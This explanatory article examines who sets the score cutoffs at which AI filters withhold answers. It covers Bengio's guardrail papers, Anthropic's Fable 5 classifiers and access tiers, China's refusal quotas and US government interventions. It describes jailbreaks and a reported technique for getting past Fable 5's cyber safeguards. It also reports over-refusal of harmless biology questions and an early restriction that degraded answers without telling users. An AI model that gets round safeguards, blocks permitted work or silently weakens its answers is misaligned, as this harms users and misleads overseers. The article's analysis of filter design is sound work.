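# Who sets the cutoffs at which AI systems withhold answers, and whether those cutoffs should be public

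## What a cutoff for withholding answers is

Some AI systems screen an answer for danger before they release it. A harm estimator, which may be a small classifier or a full language model, scores how likely the answer is to contribute to a specified harm. If the score is above a cutoff, the system withholds the answer. Lowering the cutoff stops more of the dangerous answers but also turns away more people with harmless questions. The company that built the system, a government, or a board independent of both could set the cutoff. Whoever sets it must also decide whether to publish it, since a published cutoff helps people who check the system but may also help people who want to stay just under it.

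In a series of papers from 2024 to 2026, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors developed a detailed account of how such a cutoff could work. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018 and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

### From request to answer

The proposal starts with what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own. Given a statement about the world and a context, it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training never rewards it for the real-world effects of its predictions. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), this removes the feedback loop that could teach it to manipulate people.

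*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed placing this predictor between another AI system and the outside world. When a user sends a request, the system drafts an answer that the user does not yet see. A safety rule written in ordinary language can have several plausible readings, so the predictor works these out and estimates the probability that the draft violates at least one of them. If the probability is below a threshold, software called a guardrail lets the answer through to the user. If it is above the threshold, the guardrail blocks the draft and either sends nothing or passes the request to a fallback, which is a simpler AI held within narrower bounds.

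*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changed the quantity that the guardrail compares with its cutoff. The guardrail measures how far releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm above their level if the system withheld it, so harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the answer. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Unlike a cutoff in plain probability, a cutoff in log-odds can treat very different increases in risk alike. Suppose one answer raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million, and another raises it from 1% to 2%. Both raise the log-odds by about 0.7, although the second adds ten thousand times as much risk.

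This version assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence can hurt someone, as with an urgent medical question. Their safety proof covers hidden goals inside the predictor but not people who deliberately misuse an honest system, so it doesn't guarantee that a filter against malicious users will work, even if that filter follows the same steps.

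### Why the 2024 guardrail does not use an average

Many theories of the world can fit the same data and still disagree about whether an action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where several theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm estimates can give the wrong answer if most of the theories disagree with the correct one about the danger. The highest estimate, however, can never be lower than the correct theory's.

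Suppose nine members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. A threshold of 10% would allow the action if applied to the average estimate, about 5%, but block it if applied to the highest, 50%.

Taken literally, this would let one implausible theory block everything. The paper therefore weighs each theory by its posterior probability, meaning how plausible it is given the data. One version of the guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate. Another, meant for data whose distribution shifts over time, drops theories that are too improbable relative to the leading ones and uses the highest harm estimate among the rest. The resulting bound on harm holds with a chosen probability, and only if the true theory was given some probability before the data came in.

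This kind of caution can lead a system to overestimate harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the first open problem Bengio lists is whether a system can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. The threshold doesn't have to be fixed, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues recommended a stricter one whenever the predictor's own estimate is uncertain. Bengio also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the system could reject a question when it detects that its answer is unreliable.

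### Who chooses the threshold in these papers

The 2024 and 2025 proposals don't make clear who sets the cutoff. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wanted the risk of harm to fall "below some acceptable level" but did not say who decides what is acceptable. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail allows or blocks actions "based on our risk tolerances", and "our" could refer to developers or to society at large.

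The 2026 paper is more definite, with one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment. It describes the second as a normative threshold "fixed by the designer", who also specifies the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues insist that humans should make that decision, but they do not say how anyone would know whether the designer had made it well. They also do not argue that the designer is the right party for this role.

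The second threshold exists because small risks add up. In the 2024 paper's simulation, an episode could last 25 steps. If each step carried a 10% chance of disaster, the most allowed for a single step, the chance of disaster over all 25 would be 93%.

### A rule for the number

One way to derive a cutoff is from elementary decision theory. Let p be the probability that answering causes harm, H the loss if the harm occurs, and B the value of answering, with H and B in the same unit. Answering has a benefit of B and an expected loss of p × H. The system should withhold the answer if p × H exceeds B, so the cutoff for p is B/H.

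If the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 1,000,000, the cutoff is one in a million. An answer with a one in 100,000 probability of harm has an expected harm of 10 against a benefit of 1, so the system withholds it. A million answers exactly at the cutoff would bring a million units of benefit and, on average, one harm of a million units.

Nearly all the difficulty in applying the rule is in estimating its inputs. The p in the rule is the risk that the answer adds, which may be small if a library book contains the same material. B is what the user loses when the system withholds the answer, so a good fallback makes B smaller and justifies a stricter cutoff. B also differs between a vaccine researcher and someone idly curious who asks the same question. A tenfold error in H, the harm, moves the cutoff tenfold, and an error of that size would be unremarkable for rare catastrophes. The rule also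 assumes that whoever sets the cutoff counts all of H, which a firm that bears only part of the harm may not do. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million as no worse than the certain loss of one, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the total of its individual losses will want a lower cutoff.

B/H can't be used directly in the 2026 guardrail because the rule works on the absolute rise in probability. Converting B/H to log-odds requires the background risk, which is the chance of harm if the system doesn't answer.

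### Four decisions inside "setting the cutoff"

People who talk about setting the cutoff usually treat four decisions as one: which harms count, which harm estimator the system uses, what number the cutoff is, and who is exempt.

Harm has to be defined before a cutoff can be set. The 2026 paper's examples of harm include a system that escapes human oversight and one that concentrates resources in a single actor. A commercial filter might cover help with biological weapons and ignore bad tax advice. If the definition leaves out a harm, no cutoff, however low, will reliably stop answers that cause it.

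The 2026 guardrail applies one rule to every query, but a developer can make exemptions by creating an access tier, a class of verified users for whom the cutoff is looser or absent. Publishing a strict cutoff then reveals little about what those users receive. Different parties can also make different decisions about a cutoff. For example, a legislature could define the harms and leave the developer to choose the estimator.

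That last choice matters because the same number can be strict with one estimator and lax with another. Bengio and colleagues showed this in a 2024 simulation of a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a set limit makes the game "explode" and ends it. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several thresholds. The guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every explosion at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The cautious guardrail with a long list of theories blocked almost every action, even at the higher thresholds, and so earned little reward. With a very short list, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. A fourth guardrail used the true probability of harm, and even that one allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%. The game was a toy setting, chosen so that the researchers could do the Bayesian calculations exactly.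 Still, a regulator who had required "a 10% threshold" of all these guardrails would have got very different levels of safety from them.

### False refusals, misses and calibration

A filter can block a harmless request, which is a false refusal, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats misses as "residual risk", the probability that the filter accepts harmful content. It counts false refusals and the delay the filter adds as "usability loss".

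For some policies, no guard can eliminate both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm exists that decides whether an output violates the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not cover how often errors happen in practice, so it does not show that filters are useless. A real filter's rates of both errors depend on its cutoff and on how good its estimator is.

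The table gives invented counts for 10,000 requests. "Harmful" means that an answer would lead to the specified harm.

| Harm probability given by the estimator | Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Share actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 7,992 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 1,485 | 1% |
| 10% | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

With the cutoff at 5%, the system withholds answers to the 500 requests in the bottom two rows. The 330 harmless requests among them are false refusals. The 23 harmful requests in the top two rows get answers, so they are misses. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5% reduces the misses to 8 but raises the false refusals to 1,815. The system refuses 99 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. A developer may still accept that trade-off if the harm is bad enough. The developer would then be deliberately blocking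 the 1% row, which is almost entirely harmless, as a safety margin.

An estimator is calibrated when the first column matches the last. This one is calibrated in three of the four rows. The exception is the requests it scores at 10%, of which 30% are harmful. A developer who set the cutoff at 20% would answer all 400 of those requests, believing the risk was half the permitted level when it was one and a half times that level.

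Errors of this kind are common in language models used as content moderators. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of those verdicts that are correct. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of such moderators, this error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama flagged too much, with an error of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo showed the opposite pattern and had the highest miss rate among the ranked models despite the best overall calibration, so a low average error does not ensure that a filter catches what it should.

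Deployed systems mostly apply a cutoff to classifier scores rather than to calibrated harm probabilities. The classifiers around Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 are one example. A score can be useful without being a true probability. If harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, engineers can try different cutoffs on labelled examples and keep the one that gives a tolerable mix of errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also notes that a guard model can rank unsafe examples well around its deployed threshold and still assign poor probabilities. Two of the strongest classifiers in that comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates than their accuracy would suggest. Without calibration, an outsider can't compare a cutoff of 0.8 on one classifier with 0.8 on another, or translate either directly into B/H.

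Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually estimates the chance that a text breaks a content policy, because that is what its training labels record. The rule depends instead on the chance that someone comes to harm. Suppose that one policy-breaking answer in 100,000 leads to the harm in question and that other answers never do. A harm cutoff of one in a million then corresponds to a classifier score of 0.1. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the right score is 0.001. The classifier cannot provide that rate, and evidence for it is bound to be scarce. To show with 95% confidence that answers rated at one in a million are that safe, a tester would have to follow about three million of them and see no harm.

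## How AI developers set their own cutoffs

Developers release filters without knowing how often a policy-breaking answer leads to harm, so they have to set the cutoff by other means. One example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, but its classifiers block work in several dangerous fields. Mythos 5 lacks some of those classifiers, and at launch only a small group of vetted partners could use it.

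Anthropic chose which harms to cover, trained the classifiers that estimate them, set the cutoff and decided which users are exempt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and the development of frontier language models.

### From written rules to a boundary

Anthropic's biology classifier is based on a "constitution", written rules for which requests to block and which to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised it in the weeks after launch. Staff rewrote the rules to define the permitted harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then developed training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still triggered on harmful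 and dual-use research. Dual-use research, such as growing a pathogen to make a vaccine, can serve a legitimate or malicious purpose.

The classifier learns from labelled examples rather than applying the rules directly, so a rule will work badly if the examples illustrate it badly. The labels may also come from another model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's filters, reports experiments that replaced yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a previously trained classifier. The new classifier can inherit the older one's mistakes.

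A developer can change which requests a classifier blocks by moving the cutoff on its score, or by retraining it to score the same request differently. Anthropic retrained its classifier in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and the US government responded with an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

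### Four categories of cybersecurity request

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers should tell apart, with examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
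| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Some prohibited tasks are also part of ordinary defensive work. Security teams regularly test whether an intruder could evade their antivirus software or copy data out of their network. Anthropic prohibits help with both because it judges that such help would benefit attackers far more than defenders.

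In the high-risk category, a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, may send exactly the same request as a criminal. No amount of training would let a classifier that reads only the text reliably tell them apart, so Anthropic blocked both at launch and planned to let verified professionals through separately.

Requests to find vulnerabilities are high-risk or low-risk depending on what other widely available models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, the request is high-risk. Once several other models can find it too, the same request becomes low-risk, because refusing it no longer keeps much from an attacker. This is close to the B/H rule, in which p is the risk that the answer adds. A competitor's product launch can therefore move a request from high-risk to low-risk, so someone has to keep testing competitors' models to know where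 the boundary should be.

### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected the wider margin to let fewer harmful requests through and to give some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow kind of request, and with a wide margin they may unlock only harmless work that the system was blocking as a precaution.

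The margin also allowed an earlier launch. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which made it available to everyone except biologists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and the system switched him to a weaker model. By the time he published, the same question got a normal answer. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first.

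Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those for Opus 5, a less capable model.

When Fable 5 launched, a request that triggered a classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Software developers who use Fable 5 through the programming interface get a fallback only if they set one up. Opus also has safeguards, so it may block the request too.

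A fallback lowers B in the B/H rule, which lowers the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable's answer is worth 1 to the user, Opus's answer is worth 0.9, and the possible harm is 1,000,000. If Opus answers when Fable is blocked, the user loses only 0.1 instead of 1, and the cutoff falls from one in a million to one in ten million. This cutoff applies to the added risk, which is the probability that Fable's answer causes harm minus the probability that Opus's answer does. But a researcher whose problem is too hard for Opus loses nearly the full value, so the lower cutoff is too strict for that person.

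Users can trigger the classifiers without asking anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Since at least September 2026, Anthropic has also charged users for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers stop before any output appears. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that false refusals are rarest in these categories.

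### Fixing the boundary with a false-refusal budget

Anthropic's posts on the launch, the cyber categories, the June relaunch and the biology update give no numeric cutoff. They show the boundary in diagrams, as a line that moves to block more or less. The numbers they give are results, such as the share of sessions in which a classifier triggers.

A developer can set a cutoff without estimating harm by using a false-refusal budget, which is the share of ordinary requests it is willing to block. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 ordinary conversations, nearly all harmless, and sets a budget of 0.1%. It scores every conversation with the classifier and puts the cutoff just below the hundredth-highest score, so that the filter blocks 100 of them. The developer then runs known attacks against the filter to measure how many get through.

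Anthropic's research papers report refusal rates of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of the company's filters on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, its chat service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

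To compare classifier designs, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first chose a refusal rate, then tuned each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper calls this calibration, though it doesn't involve matching stated probabilities to observed harm. Because the refusal rate was the same for every classifier, the researchers could compare them fairly by counting the attacks that got through. One design was a linear probe, a small classifier that needs little compute and reads the internal activations of the model it protects. It stopped more attacks than the smallest separate classifier and almost as many as a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

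The drop from 0.38 points to 0.1% does not cleanly measure progress, because the 2025 figure was a result on Anthropic's own traffic and the 2026 figure was a target on a public dataset. Fable 5's rate of "less than 5% of sessions" measures something else, since one session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were justified. Anthropic does not say in its posts whether it used a budget to set Fable 5's boundary.

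A budget also depends on whose requests the developer samples. A cutoff that blocks one in a thousand conversations among the general public may block a large share of a security engineer's work. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks, and an average over all sessions hides those rates.

A cutoff set by a limit on false refusals also doesn't account for the size of the harm. If a developer learns that a harm is ten times worse than it thought, the cutoff stays where it was unless someone decides to allow more false refusals. Anthropic allowed more for biology at launch, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic, but it did not publish a calculation showing why it should block almost the whole field instead of half of it.

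Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, a separate document from the classifier rules, describes the values and judgment the company wants the model to have. It says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one in a thousand users, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking mean badly, because little harm can come of them. As with B/H, the tolerable odds shrink as the harm grows. But the constitution guides the model's own judgment and sets no cutoff for the classifiers around it. The share of users who could do harm also differs from the chance that harm occurs, since many people who want to hurt others never manage it.

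### Levels that customers choose

Google lets outside programmers who use its models through the Gemini API set some of the cutoffs themselves. According to Google's 2025 documentation, a filter rates the likelihood that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For categories such as harassment and dangerous content, programmers can choose the rating at which blocking starts or turn the filter off. They cannot turn off some other protections, including those against content that endangers children.

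The bands measure probability but not severity, so a probable insult can fall in a higher band than a less probable but far more dangerous instruction. The customer has to account for severity, the H in the B/H rule, by choosing a stricter level where the harm would be worse. This is reasonable when the harm would fall mainly on the customer's own users. A children's education site and a publisher of crime fiction, for example, have good reasons to want different levels. It works badly for biological weapons, because a customer who chose a loose level would bear almost none of the damage.

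The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. But OpenAI gives selected defenders access to stronger cyber capabilities, so the cutoff depends on who the user is.

### Access tiers as several cutoffs for one model

Fable and Mythos are the clearest example of one model with several cutoffs. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the first Mythos 5 partners. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A user's access tier can have loose safeguards in one field and strict ones in another.

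Until autumn 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered one level of reduced safeguards, and only on Opus and Sonnet models. The help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, describes three tiers that also cover recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
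| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, as a test | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Anthropic runs the programme and decides who gets in. An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone can get only Defense Access.

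Nobody in any tier gets help with mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference, or with any request that has a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The US government works with Anthropic on an in-depth review of every application for Specialized Access, the highest level of access. This is one reason these reviews have no target date. Anthropic also consulted the government on which organisations should get Mythos 5.

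The Life Sciences Verification Program is the biology equivalent of the cyber programme for security work. Anthropic developed it and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Participants get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place. Biology research questions from everyone else still go to an Opus model.

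Tiers make a strict public cutoff less harmful, because the professionals it would hinder most can apply for a looser one. They also give the developer power over other people's businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic has a direct interest in some of these decisions because it competes with some of the applicants. It sells Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos. A company that wants to build its own security product on the cyber programme needs Anthropic's separate approval, and products that let customers prompt the model directly can't yet get it. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for that rule, and nothing suggests that it has used the rule to hold back a competitor.

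### The developer as judge of its own boundary

The best argument for letting developers set the cutoff is that they know things about their models that others learn late or never. Before launch, Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models, which had not been trained for the task, outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic cited this result as an example of the growing scientific ability that led it to block more of biology. A regulator without early access to the model could not have known to ask for the wider block. Linear probes, the filters that need the least compute, also depend on the developer's cooperation because they require access to the model's internal activations.

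Developers can also correct a boundary quickly. Anthropic fixed the protein question within days of launch and had a retrained cyber classifier ready less than three weeks after the June export-control order. By then it had also found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. A law that fixed the boundary in June would have been hard to amend that quickly.

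Anthropic also decides what counts as an error. Its biology post defines a false positive as a block on content that the classifier's rules place out of scope. Virology research is in scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question counts as correct. The true rate of false refusals must therefore be higher than the rate Anthropic measures. If the company redrew its categories, its reported error rate could fall even if users got the same answers.

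Outsiders have tested parts of the system. An external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch. By Anthropic's account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June retraining and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These tests are better evidence about misses, the harmful requests that get through, than a developer's word alone. They don't establish whether the safety margin was the right size, because a classifier that blocked every question about biology would also do very well on them.

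Control over the list of harms gives a developer another opportunity to favour itself. Anthropic says it restricts help with frontier model development because it worries about speeding up rivals that may lack adequate safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competition, and Anthropic's own system card describes the first version under a heading that includes the words "competitive use safeguards". That version worsened answers without telling the user, until an outcry led Anthropic to replace it with a visible fallback. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the restriction serves safety and how much serves business, and they couldn't learn either motive from the cutoff itself.

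## Cutoffs set or forced by governments

A government can change a developer's cutoffs without running its own classifier. China sets the refusal rates that a chatbot should reach on test questions. The European Union, California and New York require developers to set their own risk limits and then hold them to those limits. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and Anthropic made its cyber classifier stricter before the models came back online. Earlier that year the US Defense Department had demanded that Anthropic drop limits on military use.

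### Refusal quotas in China

China's national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. Under an annex on test methods, the tester randomly draws at least 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more that the model should refuse, and at least 300 from a bank of 500 or more that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

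The questions to refuse must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or the subversion of state power, and nine are forms of discrimination. Biological weapons and hacking are not listed, though a catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit may cover them. The questions to answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by refusing every question about politics.

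The cap on false refusals is the most distinctive part of the Chinese standard. Anthropic, by contrast, decided for itself how many harmless requests Fable 5 would block. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost the whole field of biology, so it would have failed under a similar cap if the question bank had included harmless biology questions. The standard makes an exception for models built for one field. Subjects irrelevant to that field can be left out of the questions the model should answer, but they then move to the questions it should refuse.

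The standard applies to service providers and also serves as a reference for government departments and outside evaluators, so any of them could run the test. Providers must have a procedure for reassessing their systems after an important update. The refusal rates appear in an annex marked "for reference", and it is uncertain how binding the document as a whole is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, added a note that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

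A quota of this kind limits how often a model errs on a list of questions, but it does not set a harm probability above which the model must refuse. For example, with invented numbers, if a developer's harm estimator scores 95% of the questions to refuse above 0.4 and only 5% of the questions to answer above 0.2, the developer can choose any cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4 and pass. If a weaker estimator scored 95% of the questions to refuse above 0.2 and 5% of the questions to answer above 0.4, no cutoff would pass, so the quota mostly tests whether the estimator can tell the two sets of questions apart.

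It also counts every mistake equally. A model can answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass, even if they are the 15 most dangerous. The result also depends partly on which questions are drawn. If a model answers 30 of the 500 questions in a bank that it should refuse, its true error rate is 6%, but a random draw of 300 will include 15 or fewer of those 30 about one time in six, and the model will pass.

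Developers can train a model to pass a test like this. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and testing again. Developers could do the same with the refusal questions. A model trained on 500 of them might learn to refuse those wordings but still answer the same requests phrased differently. The standard calls for monthly updates to the banks, which helps only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. The test would be harder to train for if an outside body wrote the questions and kept them secret.

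### Laws that leave the choice to the developer

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the companies could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or by other factors such as safeguards. Later rules in Europe and the United States gave such promises legal weight but let the companies choose the levels.

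The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. A company that signs the code defines its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge those criteria, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

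California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives the state less say over where thresholds are set. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer with a lax threshold can satisfy this part of the law by describing the threshold honestly and keeping to it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

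All these thresholds apply to whole models and determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer still decides how sensitive the classifier should be. Anthropic could change the score at which Fable 5 withholds an answer without changing the threshold that made the classifier necessary.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government acted much more directly on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, by answering the Amazon researchers' report with an export-control order. The order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce, barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

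Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. By then the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and it said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially stop new releases at every frontier developer. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

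The argument that other models can do the same is strong for a single finding but weaker as a general rule. Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company measures its added risk against what it expects competitors to release, all of them may behave recklessly because each assumes the others will. A regulator that always accepted the argument would let the least careful company decide what counts as safe.

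The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retrained classifier. Anthropic said that the reported technique had given access only to routine defensive work, a borderline case that its safeguards blocked as a precaution. By that account, the order made the filter stricter where the danger was already low, and programmers got more false refusals as a result. Anthropic did not publish how much false refusals had increased, so outsiders can't weigh the increase against the benefit.

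Anthropic cited praise for its safeguards from testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce, the department that issued the order. If the praise covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones, it is unclear what standard the old ones had failed to meet.

The order may have had a longer-lasting effect on testing than on the classifier. When access resumed, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps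 with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could give officials a reason to leave a minor finding alone, although the companies writing it are the ones officials would be judging.

### The Defense Department's demand for fewer limits

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

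The administration then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government next told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. It also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

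The dispute was about which harms count and who decides, rather than about a classifier score, because the two prohibitions were contract terms. A contract allowing all lawful uses would replace the developer's list of harms with whatever the law forbids, leaving the developer no contractual basis for ruling out a legal use it considered too dangerous.

The government still used the model's refusals as evidence in court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court found that fear reasonable. In terms of the B/H rule,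 the government was arguing that B, the value lost when the system withholds an answer, can include soldiers' lives.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that case and called the ban "illegal and baseless", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how governments should use AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports.

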